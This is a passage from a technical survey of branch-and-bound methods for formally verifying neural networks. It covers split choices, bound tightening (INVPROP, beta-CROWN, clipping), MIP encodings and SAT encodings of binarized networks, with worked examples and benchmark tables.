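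The type of split also accounted for little of the difference. Bunel and colleagues ran two simpler versions of their method, one that cut the longest side of the input region and one that split on phases, and found only a small gap. Most of BaBSB's advantage came from a better rule for choosing the cut and from recomputing the bounds on every neuron after each split. Input cuts helped indirectly, because they leave a box of inputs on which that rule is fast to evaluate.

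Image queries have far more inputs. Suppose 784 pixels vary by the same amount and have weights of equal size in a neuron's weighted sum. Halving the range of one pixel narrows the interval for z by only about 0.06 per cent. Fixing a phase removes one neuron's relaxation error completely, however many inputs there are.

In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested this on two convolutional networks for MNIST digits, with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs. They began with easy queries, which a general-purpose solver could finish within 100 seconds. BaBSB solved some of these but did much worse than the solver. A new method, BaBSR, which splits on phases, did better than the solver.

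Four other methods that split on phases, including Reluplex and Planet, solved none of the easy queries in the same time. One of them recomputed the tightest available bounds after every split and spent too long on each subproblem. Phase splits therefore worked on these networks only when combined with bounds that were quick to compute and a good rule for choosing which neuron to split.

The number of inputs doesn't always predict which kind of split works best, either. The same paper includes 81 artificial queries on small networks with 5 to 25 inputs, in which the neurons within a layer are strongly correlated. Methods that split the input ranges did worst on these queries, despite the small number of inputs. When neurons are correlated, fixing the phase of one also tightens the bounds on the others, so a single phase split can settle several neurons.

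### Cuts along hyperplanes

Ordinary input cuts are parallel to the axes, while the boundary between a neuron's two phases usually is not. This can prevent a proof altogether. The network from the previous section that computes the larger of two numbers a and b, both between 0 and 1, has the output

a + ReLU(b − a).

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Splitting at a = 0.5 lowers the bound to 1.33 in the upper half, and splitting that half at a = 0.75 lowers it to 1.2. After n such splits, the bound in the last piece is (2^n + 2)/(2^n + 1), which is always above 1.

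Cutting b as well does not help, because some box always contains the corner where a = b = 1, and the neuron is still unstable in that box. A verifier limited to these cuts would eventually prove that the output never exceeds 1.01, but never the exact bound of 1. A phase split proves the exact bound with two cases. The output is b when the neuron is active and a when it is inactive, and neither can exceed 1.

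Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, obtain the same effect by cutting the input region along the line b = a. With more than two inputs, such a flat boundary is called a hyperplane. Their verifier, DCut, makes each cut as follows:

1. It runs bound propagation, which gives every neuron a lower and an upper linear expression in the inputs.
2. It chooses an unstable neuron and forms up to three regions. In the first, the lower expression is at least 0, so the neuron must be active. In the second, the upper expression is at most 0, so the neuron must be inactive. The third contains the inputs for which the expressions leave the phase open.
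3. It changes coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and uses a linear programming solver to find a box around each region in the new coordinates.
4. It repeats bound propagation in the new coordinates and then in the old ones, keeping the tightest limits and any phases it has settled.

For a neuron in the first layer, the lower and upper expressions are the same, so two regions are enough. In deeper layers, the boundary between the phases can bend, and a flat cut can only approximate it.

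Even for the maximum of two numbers, the verifier must return to the old coordinates in the last step. The new box extends beyond the original square, and the upper bound on the output over that box is still 1.5. But since the verifier now knows that the neuron is active, it can use the old coordinates to get a bound of 1.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that cuts parallel to the axes, on the ACAS Xu queries. DCut analysed fewer subproblems in 93.53 per cent of the queries. In one case it needed to verify 64 subproblems, while ReluVal needed to verify 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58 per cent of the queries, because it calls a linear programming solver for every cut. Hjort and Rezine did not compare DCut with any of the leading current verifiers, and they leave combining their cuts with tools such as α,β-CROWN to future work.

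### Choosing the split

The most thorough way to choose a split is to try every one, compute bounds on the two resulting subproblems, and keep the split with the best bounds. In integer programming this is called full strong branching. With 1,000 unstable neurons, choosing one split this way takes 2,000 bound computations, so verifiers use estimates instead.

BaBSB comes close to full strong branching, but only for input cuts. It tries cutting each input's range in the middle and quickly computes a loose limit for each half. It then chooses the input whose worse half has the best limit. On the small network, x1 and x2 tie because the worse half of each has a limit of 8/3. Bunel and colleagues mention the alternative of judging a cut by its better half, which would choose x1 because one of its halves has a limit of 4/3.

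For phases, BaBSR estimates the effect of every possible split from a single backward pass through the network. Take a neuron with limits l and u and a constant b in its pre-activation, and suppose its output has a positive coefficient c in the formula for the upper limit on y. Relaxing the neuron adds a constant to that limit. BaBSR estimates that fixing the phase will lower the limit by

c·u(b − l)/(u − l) if the neuron becomes inactive, and
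c·l(b − u)/(u − l) if it becomes active.

The smaller of these is the neuron's score, and BaBSR splits on the neuron with the highest score.

In the small network, both neurons have b = 0, c = 1, l = −2 and u = 2, so every estimate is 1. This is correct for the inactive case, where the limit falls from 3 to 2, but wrong for the active case, where the limit stays at 3. In the active case, the constant falls from 2 to 1, but the line for h1 becomes steeper, which raises the largest value of the terms in x1 and x2 from 1 to 2. BaBSR ignores this increase because calculating it would take separate backward passes for each neuron.

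The estimates are least reliable when neurons are strongly correlated, since fixing one phase then changes the bounds on many other neurons. They may also get worse as the search goes deeper. On the smaller MNIST network, BaBSR was well ahead of the general-purpose solver on easy queries but slightly behind on the hardest ones. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the scores stopped being useful after many splits. On the larger network, where each subproblem took longer and the search had time for far fewer splits, BaBSR stayed ahead throughout.

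Filtered smart branching (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*) uses the scores only to draw up a shortlist. It takes at most two neurons from each layer: the one with the highest score, and the one whose relaxation error has the largest estimated effect on the output. It then computes bounds for both phases of each shortlisted neuron, using CROWN and another fast method, and chooses the neuron whose worse phase has the best bound. For an ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers, the shortlist has at most 12 of the 300 neurons.

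De Palma and colleagues report that filtered smart branching produces much smaller search trees than BaBSR. They also found it competitive with a 2020 method by Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar that, unlike filtered smart branching, requires training a neural network to imitate strong branching. Their complete verifier, BaDNB, cut average verification times by factors of up to 50 compared with earlier systems, though part of this gain came from faster bounding on a GPU rather than from the branching rule.

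### Which subproblem comes first

The order in which a verifier visits subproblems matters mainly when the query is SAT. One counterexample ends the search, so a verifier that starts with a subproblem that contains one may never have to check the others. If the query is UNSAT, the verifier has to refute every subproblem, and changing the order saves little.

Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues use this in Oliva, a verifier they presented in 2025 in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Oliva ranks the open subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. A subproblem ranks higher when its limit on the margin is further below 0, because it then appears to violate the property by more. It also ranks higher when more splits have been made, because the relaxation then contains fewer impossible behaviours and an apparent violation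 is more likely to be real.

Oliva has two versions. The greedy one always takes the subproblem with the highest rank. The other is based on simulated annealing, a search technique in which a "temperature" falls over time. It often visits low-ranked subproblems while the temperature is high and becomes greedier as the temperature falls. This protects the search against a misleading ranking.

On 690 queries for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. It was particularly efficient on SAT queries.

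Not every verifier before Oliva searched in the "first come, first served" order that Oliva's developers describe as usual. Bunel and colleagues already took the subproblem with the lowest limit on the margin first. BaDNB does much the same with batches of 100 to 1,600 subproblems, which it processes together on a GPU. Oliva adds the number of splits as a factor in the ordering, along with the option of annealing.

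### How long to spend on each subproblem

In the earlier comparison of α-CROWN with BaBSR, the faster bounding method did better despite producing more subproblems, but on small networks the slower method can do better. On 20 of the ACAS Xu queries, Bunel and colleagues measured an average of 1.81 seconds per subproblem for BaBSB and 0.0015 seconds for Planet. BaBSB still outperformed Planet because its tighter bounds and better splits produced far fewer subproblems.

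On larger networks, BaDNB computes the bounds on hidden neurons only once, before the first split. De Palma and colleagues found that the extra subproblems it could visit more than made up for the looser bounds.

BaDNB adjusts how long it spends bounding the network's output. Its bounding method tightens a bound step by step and can stop after any step. Early in the search, another split usually helps more than extra steps do, but splitting helps less as the subproblems get smaller. BaDNB keeps a running average of how much the bound improves from each subproblem to its parts. It increases the number of steps when this average falls below the improvement expected from extra steps, adjusted for the time they take.

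### Activation functions other than ReLU

The natural place to split a ReLU is z = 0, because the function is exactly linear on each side. Smooth activation functions such as tanh have no linear pieces, but a verifier can still divide the range of z into intervals and use a separate relaxation on each.

De Palma and colleagues give a condition for when this is worthwhile. Each interval has a smallest convex region that contains the function's graph there. Splitting helps if these regions together cover less than the smallest convex region for the whole range.

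For example, suppose z lies between −2 and 2. Tanh is 0 at z = 0, but the smallest convex region for the whole range allows outputs from about −0.20 to 0.20 there. After a split at 0, the regions for the two intervals meet only at the point (0, 0), so the only output allowed at z = 0 is the correct one. At z = 1 the improvement is smaller, with the width of the allowed output range falling from 0.38 to 0.28.

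Further splits reduce the error again, but no finite number removes it, because tanh is curved on every interval. The verifier therefore needs the property to hold with some margin. It also has to choose where to split, which is rarely necessary with ReLUs. Filtered smart branching also works for sigmoid and tanh if its scores use suitable upper and lower bounding lines for those functions, such as those in CROWN.

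### Leaving the splits to a mixed-integer solver

Instead of writing its own branch-and-bound loop, a verifier can translate the query for a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer linear programming (MIP) extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues use an encoding by Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake, which gives each unstable ReLU a variable δ that is either 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

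h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the third inequality makes h equal to 0 and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. If δ = 1, the fourth inequality makes h equal to z and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and the solver's answer is exact apart from rounding.

To solve such a problem, the solver starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. The largest h it can then reach is where uδ and z − l(1 − δ) are equal, which happens at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

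h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

the upper side of the triangle. So the solver begins with the same relaxation as a specialised verifier, and when it sets a δ to 0 or 1 it is splitting on a phase.

The encoding needs values for l and u, and the solver's speed depends on how tight they are. Suppose the verifier has only the bounds −10 and 10 for both pre-activations in the small network. These bounds are valid, so the encoding is still exact, but the upper line is now z/2 + 5. The limit on y over the whole square rises from 3 to 11. The limit is 6 with the first neuron inactive and 7 with it active. Neither case closes, so the solver has to go through all four phase combinations. Tight bounds also reduce the number of variables, since a neuron they show to be stable needs no δ.

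For their small networks, Bunel and colleagues obtained the bounds l and u by solving linear programs with the triangle relaxation, one layer at a time. They also gave the solver the original ReLU equations with no such encoding. On 500 queries about vehicle collisions, this version returned several incorrect counterexamples.

The MIP approach did best on the networks with strongly correlated neurons. It also did slightly better than BaBSR on the hardest queries for the smaller MNIST network, but fell behind on the larger one. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that uses a similar MIP encoding in its complete mode, did better than the basic MIP method on the larger network and worse on the smaller one. Bunel and colleagues suggest that ERAN's neuron bounds, which take longer to compute but may be tighter, could explain both results.

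## Tightening bounds with the property and the case decisions

A counterexample must lie within the input bounds, produce the unwanted output, and satisfy the case decisions that define its subproblem. A verifier can use the last two constraints to tighten the bounds on the inputs and on every neuron, including those in early layers.

### Working backwards from the unwanted output

The verifier assumes that a counterexample exists and works out what must be true of it. If this leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the verifier returns UNSAT.

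In the small network, the unwanted condition is y > 2.5, and interval arithmetic puts h1 and h2 between 0 and 2. Since y = h1 + h2,

h1 = y − h2 > 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

A ReLU has a positive output only in its active phase, so z1 > 0.5, and likewise z2 > 0.5. With both neurons active, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. This contradicts y > 2.5 and proves the property without a case split.

The last step uses a linear formula in which x2 cancels. Intervals alone are also enough, although they gave a limit of 4 when the verifier only worked forwards. They need a few more steps:

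1. Since x1 + x2 > 0.5 and x1 ≤ 1, x2 must be above −0.5. Since x1 − x2 > 0.5, it must also be below 0.5.
2. Both pre-activations are therefore below 1.5, so h1 and h2 must each exceed 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.
3. Now x1 + x2 > 1 requires x2 > 0, while x1 − x2 > 1 requires x2 < 0. No input satisfies both.

The limits found this way apply only to counterexamples. For example, the input (0, 0) is in the region but gives z1 = 0, which violates the limit z1 > 0.5 derived above. A verifier therefore can't reuse these limits for a different property. If the unwanted condition is a set of alternatives joined by "or", as in image robustness queries, the verifier can work backwards from each alternative separately.

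The gain also depends on how strict the unwanted condition is. With y > 1.5, the same first step gives h1 > −0.5, which adds no information because a ReLU's output is never negative.

### INVPROP: the same idea with linear bounds

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, which uses a Lagrange multiplier to add the output constraint to linear bound propagation. The multiplier is a non-negative number that sets how much weight the constraint has in the bound.

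Suppose the verifier wants a lower limit on x1 among the counterexamples. For all of them, 2.5 − y is negative, so for any multiplier γ ≥ 0,

x1 ≥ x1 + γ(2.5 − y).

Backward substitution has already shown that y ≤ x1 + 2. The right-hand side is therefore at least

x1 + γ(0.5 − x1) = (1 − γ)x1 + 0.5γ.

With γ = 0, the minimum of this expression is −1, the original limit on x1. With γ = 1, x1 cancels and the minimum is 0.5, so every counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5. Any non-negative γ gives a valid limit, so INVPROP can improve γ and the slopes α of the lower lines together by gradient steps.

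The same calculation raises the lower limits on the hidden neurons z1 and z2 from −2 to −0.5. The split at x1 = 0.5 in the section on bound propagation gave the same ranges. They limit y to at most 2.4, so no input can satisfy y > 2.5. In INVPROP's calculation, this appears as a lower limit on x1 that increases without bound. Since 2.5 − y is now at least 0.1, x1 would have to be at least −1 + 0.1γ for every γ, however large.

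The interval argument reached z1 > 0.5 in one step, whereas INVPROP first reached only −0.5 because it uses the triangle relaxation, which allows a positive output even when z1 is negative. Linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals, but not at every step.

Ordinary bound propagation computes each layer's bounds from the layers before it. Including the output constraint makes the bounds depend on later layers too. INVPROP therefore works from the last hidden layer back to the inputs and repeats this pass until the bounds stop improving. On one small control network, Kotha and colleagues found that repeating the pass narrowed the hidden neurons' ranges by two orders of magnitude. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of layers, so for large networks they suggest tightening only the layers near the output.

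INVPROP was tested on a version of YOLO, an object detector, with 167,000 neurons. Of 464 robustness queries, α,β-CROWN verified 348 without tightening any hidden layer. It verified 48 of the other 116 within five minutes each. With INVPROP applied to the last two hidden layers, α,β-CROWN verified 6 more, and almost all the queries took less time.

The gains on four smaller MNIST networks were also modest. With 50 images per network, the total number of certified images rose from 149 to 154. DeepSRGR, an earlier method that uses the output constraint through a linear programming solver, certified 133 in total, although on one network it certified 31 to INVPROP's 30. DeepSRGR had no reported time limit and took an average of 781 to 8,960 seconds per query, depending on the network, compared with 1.0 to 8.7 seconds for INVPROP.

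INVPROP helps more when the input region is so large that it provides little information. This happens when finding a preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. For a moving vehicle, these could be all the states from which it will hit an obstacle. Kotha and colleagues traced such states back over ten time steps for a simple controller. INVPROP enclosed them in a region 1.46 times their volume, as estimated from a million samples. The previous best method's region was about 4,000 times too large and took more than twice as long to compute.

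The network for that controller has only two inputs and 21 neurons per time step, and larger preimages remain difficult. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the problem being #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula. They instead use random decision trees to propose regions and give statistical guarantees about them, which hold with high confidence but are not proofs.

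### β-CROWN: adding case decisions to the bound

When a verifier fixes a neuron's phase, CROWN uses the correct line for that neuron but does not enforce the constraint on the sign of its pre-activation. It therefore computes its bound over the whole input box, including inputs that violate this constraint.

β-CROWN, introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, includes the sign constraint through a multiplier β. Take the case in which the first neuron of the small network is inactive, so x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Suppose the verifier needs an upper limit on 2·x1 + x2, which could be the pre-activation of another neuron with the same inputs. Over the whole square the limit is 3, reached at (1, 1), but that corner is outside the case.

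For any β ≥ 0, the quantity −β(x1 + x2) is never negative in this case, so adding it cannot make the upper limit invalid:

2·x1 + x2 ≤ 2·x1 + x2 − β(x1 + x2) = (2 − β)x1 + (1 − β)x2.

The maximum of the last expression over the square is |2 − β| + |1 − β|. It is 3 when β = 0, 2 when β = 0.5 and 1 when β = 1. The bound of 1 is exact because the input (1, −1) belongs to the case and reaches it.

In a deeper network, β-CROWN makes this adjustment during backward substitution. At each neuron whose phase the verifier has fixed, it adds the neuron's β to the coefficient of the pre-activation, or subtracts it, and then continues towards the inputs. For fixed multipliers, the running time grows with network size at the same rate as CROWN's. A few gradient steps improve the values of α and β, and the verifier can stop at any time with a valid bound. With the best α and β, and with the limits l and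 u on the hidden neurons held fixed, the bound equals that of a linear program that includes all the case decisions.

The multipliers also reveal cases that contain no inputs. The first section gave the example of two neurons with pre-activations z and z + 1, where the first cannot be active while the second is strictly inactive. An upper limit for that combination would remain valid after adding βz and subtracting β(z + 1), which together lower it by β. Since β can be arbitrarily large, the limit can be lowered without bound, so the case must be empty. CROWN alone can't detect such cases, so a complete verifier that uses it also needs a linear programming solver. Branch-and-bound with β-CROWN is complete without one.

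*Beta-CROWN* compares this method with the α-CROWN verifier of Xu and colleagues, which leaves out the sign constraints. The table shows results for three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 queries each and a one-hour time limit. The β-CROWN results use BaBSR to choose the splits.

| Network | α-CROWN: average time | α-CROWN: timeouts | β-CROWN: average time | β-CROWN: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 695 s | 17% | 226 s | 6% |
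| Wide | 496 s | 9% | 118 s | 3% |
| Deep | 106 s | 1% | 6 s | 0% |

On the deep network, the average number of branches fell from 2,455 to 205, as expected from tighter bounds. On the other two networks, β-CROWN examined more branches than the older verifier but finished sooner, so some of its advantage came from processing branches faster. The older verifier's results came from its developers, so hardware differences may explain part of the gap.

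Stopping the search early makes β-CROWN an incomplete verifier. *Beta-CROWN* compares this version with the multi-neuron relaxation PRIMA. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, PRIMA certified 59.8 per cent of 1,000 images, taking 42 seconds per image on average. β-CROWN with filtered smart branching certified 72.7 per cent, taking 7 seconds per image. An attack showed that no verifier could certify more than 73.2 per cent, so simple relaxations with many splits came close to the best possible result on this network.

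β-CROWN can also tighten the limits on hidden neurons, but each neuron would need its own optimisation, and Zhou and colleagues say that the extra work outweighs the benefit. Their Clip-and-Verify method is a faster way to update the hidden neurons. It has two algorithms, relaxed clipping and complete clipping.

### Relaxed clipping: a smaller input box

Bound propagation produces a linear expression in the inputs for each bound. Verifiers usually calculate the expression's largest or smallest value and then discard the expression. Clip-and-Verify keeps it as a constraint.

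For the small network, backward substitution gave y ≤ x1 + 2. A counterexample must have y > 2.5, so x1 + 2 must be at least 2.5, which leaves x1 between 0.5 and 1. Relaxed clipping replaces the square with this smaller box, where the upper bound on y is again 2.4. This is below 2.5, so the property holds. Clipping makes the earlier split at x1 = 0.5 unnecessary, because the bound already rules out every input with x1 < 0.5.

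The general calculation uses a closed formula. Suppose the constraint is

a1·x1 + a2·x2 + … + an·xn + c ≤ 0.

To find a new limit on the input xi, set all the other inputs to the ends of their ranges that make their terms as small as possible. If those terms then add up to m, the limit is

xi ≤ (−c − m)/ai when ai is positive, and
xi ≥ (−c − m)/ai when ai is negative.

The verifier keeps the tighter of the old and new limits. Applying the formula to every input variable gives the smallest box that contains every point of the old box satisfying the constraint.

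It can also save a phase split. In the previous section, making the first neuron active gave y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, with a maximum of 3, so the verifier had to split again on the second neuron. A counterexample in this case must satisfy

1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 1.5.

Setting x2 to 1 shows that x1 must be at least 2/3, and setting x1 to 1 shows that x2 must be at least 0. In this smaller box, z2 runs from −1/3 to 1. The upper line for the second neuron is now 0.75·z2 + 0.25, so

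y ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0.75(x1 − x2) + 0.25 = 1.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.25 ≤ 2.25.

The case closes without the second split.

Case decisions also provide constraints. If a case requires a neuron in a deep layer to be active, its pre-activation z must be at least 0. The upper linear expression for z is never below z, so it must also be at least 0, which gives a linear constraint on the inputs. If the case requires the neuron to be inactive, the lower expression must be at most 0. The same method works for other activation functions, where a split may divide the range of z at a point other than 0.

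Zhou and colleagues found that when a verifier cuts the input box, it is better to clip after the cut than before. The constraint applies to both halves and is often more restrictive on a smaller box. For instance, in the half where x2 ≤ 0.5, the constraint above requires x1 to be at least 5/6 instead of 2/3.

When there are several constraints, the verifier can apply each one to the original box in parallel and keep the tightest limits. Applying them one after another can shrink the box further, but the result may depend on their order. If a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, the subproblem is empty and the verifier can discard it.

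### Complete clipping: the best multiplier without gradient steps

Relaxed clipping does not tighten the bound in the β-CROWN example. The constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0 removes half of the square, but each variable can still be 1 when the other is −1. The smallest box around the remaining triangle is therefore the original square, and the upper limit on 2·x1 + x2 stays at 3.

This happens more often with many inputs. Suppose 784 inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and their sum must be at most −700. Only a tiny part of the box satisfies this constraint, but the box does not shrink in any direction, because any single input can still be 1 if the other 783 add up to as little as −783.

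Complete clipping avoids the problem by applying the constraint directly to a neuron's bound. It maximises the neuron's linear expression over the part of the box that satisfies the constraint. Like β-CROWN, it does this by optimising a multiplier β, but with a single constraint it can find the best value exactly.

In the example, the limit for a given β is |2 − β| + |1 − β|. Its slope changes only at the breakpoints β = 1 and β = 2, where one of the coefficients is zero. The limit falls with slope −2 until β = 1, stays level until β = 2, and then rises with slope 2. The algorithm sorts the breakpoints and stops at the first one after which the limit no longer falls. This gives β = 1 and a limit of 1. With n inputs, the running time is on the order of n log n, mostly for sorting.

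The calculation is equivalent to a standard method for packing a knapsack with divisible items, as a reviewer pointed out to Zhou and colleagues. It starts at the corner (1, 1), where 2·x1 + x2, the quantity being maximised, is 3 but x1 + x2 exceeds its limit by 2. Lowering either input by 1 reduces the excess by 1, but lowering x1 reduces the quantity being maximised by 2, while lowering x2 reduces it by only 1. It is therefore best to lower x2 from 1 to −1, which removes the excess and leaves a maximum of 1.

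Tighter limits on hidden neurons can settle phases that the verifier never had to split. Zhou and colleagues give an example with the pre-activations

z1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6 and z2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7,

where x1 lies between −1 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 1. Without constraints, z2 can reach 5. If the first neuron is inactive, relaxed clipping lowers the upper limit on z2 to about −2.7 and complete clipping lowers it to the exact value of −3. With either algorithm, the second neuron must also be inactive.

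When there are several constraints, complete clipping optimises one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed. The resulting bound is always valid but may not be the tightest possible. In a test on one ACAS Xu query with about 30 million bound calculations, Zhou and colleagues compared the algorithm with Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver. Complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per call, with an average error of 0.00085. Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds per call, with an average error of 0.0007. PDLP, a solver that can run on GPUs, was also slow and failed to return a valid bound in 38 per cent of calls even with 20 iterations.

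### Fewer subproblems, but not always less time

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three sets of queries in which the verifier splits the input region. The sets were ACAS Xu, lsnc (stability of neural network controllers) and nn4sys (networks that replace parts of computer systems). In the table, "relaxed" includes clipping after each cut, and "complete" uses both algorithms. Times are totals for the queries each version verified.

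| Queries | Method | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | No clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| lsnc | Relaxed | 66.4 million | 98 s |
| lsnc | Complete | 5.3 million | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | No clipping | 7.2 million | 281 s |
| ACAS Xu | Relaxed | 2.6 million | 150 s |
| ACAS Xu | Complete | 1.5 million | 169 s |
| nn4sys | No clipping | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| nn4sys | Relaxed | 2.3 million | 1,166 s |
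| nn4sys | Complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping left the fewest subproblems on all three sets but was fastest only on lsnc. There, it cut the number of subproblems by 96 per cent but the total time by only 27 per cent, because the average time per subproblem rose about twentyfold. On nn4sys, it cut the number of subproblems by about half, but the average time per subproblem nearly quadrupled, so the total time rose by 80 per cent. Relaxed clipping removed almost as many subproblems on nn4sys and reduced the total time.

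The savings on ACAS Xu came mainly from a few hard queries. On the easy ones, every version took about one second. One hard query exceeded the time limit without clipping but took 9.2 seconds with basic relaxed clipping and 6.9 seconds with complete clipping. Across ACAS Xu, lsnc and nn4sys, this was the only query verified with clipping but not without it.

A verifier can make complete clipping faster by applying it to only some neurons. Zhou and colleagues select them with part of the BaBSR score, which estimates how much each neuron's relaxation loosens the output bound. On queries for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, tightening the top 20 neurons in each layer took an average of 15.1 seconds and left 342 subproblems per query. Tightening every neuron left 278 subproblems but took 22.7 seconds. On lsnc, however, tightening all the neurons in the selected layers was fastest,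 so the best number of neurons depends on the network.

For image classifiers, where the verifier splits on phases, complete clipping gave small but consistent improvements over β-CROWN:

| Queries | β-CROWN verified | With clipping | Most that could be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL22 | 20 | 22 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 140 | 157 |

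Combining clipping with cuts learned from refuted subproblems raised all four results further, to 27, 64, 131 and 144. On a small vision transformer, which has activation functions other than ReLU, clipping raised the share of verified queries from 59 to 61 per cent and reduced the average time for verified queries from 22.0 to 10.8 seconds.

The benefit was clearest on two much harder tasks involving controllers for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The verifier had to show that a controller would bring the simulated drone back to a stable state from a large range of positions and speeds. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN finished neither task within the three-day limit. On the smaller task, relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, while complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. Only complete clipping finished the larger task, in 29 hours. These queries restrict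 the states to a narrow band inside a large box, so constraints that remove irrelevant parts of the box may be especially useful.

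## Binarized networks: verification as a pure SAT problem

In a binarized neural network, every weight and activation is either +1 or −1. Each neuron adds its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs +1 if the total is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, point out that these networks need little memory and replace most arithmetic with operations on single bits, which is why developers have used them in small embedded devices.

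A ReLU can output any non-negative number, but a binarized neuron has only two possible outputs, so one Boolean variable represents its output. The whole query then becomes a Boolean formula, which a SAT solver can decide without linear programming.

### Each neuron counts agreements

When an input and its weight are both +1 or −1, their product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. If a of a neuron's n inputs agree with their weights, the weighted sum is a − (n − a) = 2a − n. With a constant b, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when 2a − n + b ≥ 0, or

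a ≥ (n − b)/2.

Since a is a whole number, rounding the right-hand side up to a whole number k does not change the neuron's behaviour. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least k of its inputs agree with their weights, a condition called a cardinality constraint.

Take a neuron with five inputs and the pre-activation

z = x1 + x2 − x3 + x4 − x5 + 0.4.

The threshold is (5 − 0.4)/2 = 2.3, which rounds up to 3. Each Boolean variable is true when the corresponding value is +1, so an input agrees with its weight when its literal among x1, x2, ¬x3, x4 and ¬x5 is true. The output variable v is true exactly when at least three of these five literals are true.

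Trained networks usually also rescale each sum before taking its sign, which is called batch normalization. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this step only moves the threshold, or reverses the comparison if the scaling factor is negative. The scaling factors are real numbers, but the threshold can safely be rounded because the count of agreements is always a whole number.

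The last layer computes a score for each class instead of taking a sign. To compare two classes, the verifier subtracts one score from the other. Inputs with the same weight for both classes cancel out, and the rest count twice, so the condition that the wrong class scores higher is another cardinality constraint. The allowed pixel changes also become Boolean constraints. Narodytska and colleagues first reduce each pixel to +1 or −1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, preserve more of the image's detail by dividing the brightness range into steps and using several Boolean variables to count the steps.

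### Propagation through one neuron

A solver that knows some of the values around a neuron can often derive the others:

| Already known | What follows | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| k inputs agree | The output is +1 | 3 agree |
| n − k + 1 inputs disagree | The output is −1 | 3 disagree |
| The output is +1 and n − k inputs disagree | All other inputs agree | 2 disagree |
| The output is −1 and k − 1 inputs agree | All other inputs disagree | 2 agree |

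Suppose x1 and x2 are +1 and x3 is −1. Three inputs match their weights, so the output is +1 whatever x4 and x5 are.

Now suppose the solver has fixed the output at +1, x1 at −1 and x3 at +1. Two inputs disagree, so the other three must agree, which gives x2 = +1, x4 = +1 and x5 = −1. If these inputs are outputs of neurons in the previous layer, the same rules may fix values further back. If a third input disagreed, it would contradict the output of +1, and the solver could discard the case.

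These steps are unit propagation. If v is true, every group of three literals must contain a true one, which gives ten clauses such as (¬v ∨ x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x2). With v true, x1 false and x3 true, only x2 can still satisfy this clause. Ten similar clauses cover the case where v is false.

The calculation resembles interval propagation, with a count in place of z. The count is at least the number of inputs known to agree, and at most that number plus the number of undecided inputs. But it introduces no relaxation error, because the rules find every value that a single neuron's constraint forces.

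The four rules can still miss what several neurons imply together. For example, a second neuron might have the same five inputs and constant as the first, but with every weight reversed. It outputs +1 when at least three inputs disagree with the first neuron's weights, so exactly one of the two neurons outputs +1. If the only value fixed so far is the first neuron's output of +1, none of the four rules fixes the second neuron's output. So the solver still has to search by trying a value for some variable, propagating, and backing up when it reaches a contradiction.

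Exact verification of binarized networks is still hard in the worst case. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete by turning any SAT formula into a binarized network. Each clause becomes a neuron with a threshold of 1, and a final neuron requires all the clause neurons to output +1.

They also describe an easy special case, in which a single-colour rectangle covers part of an image. As the colour value rises, each first-layer neuron changes its output at most once. With N neurons in that layer, the network can behave in at most N + 1 ways for each position of the rectangle, so a verifier needs to test only one colour for each of these behaviours.

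### Five million clauses for 500 neurons

Listing every group of literals takes only 20 clauses for the five-input neuron, but about 2 × 10^29 for a neuron that needs 50 agreements out of 100. Narodytska and colleagues avoid this with a sequential counter, an encoding that adds variables for partial counts. The variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens in two cases:

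- r(i − 1, j) is already true, or
- literal i and r(i − 1, j − 1) are both true.

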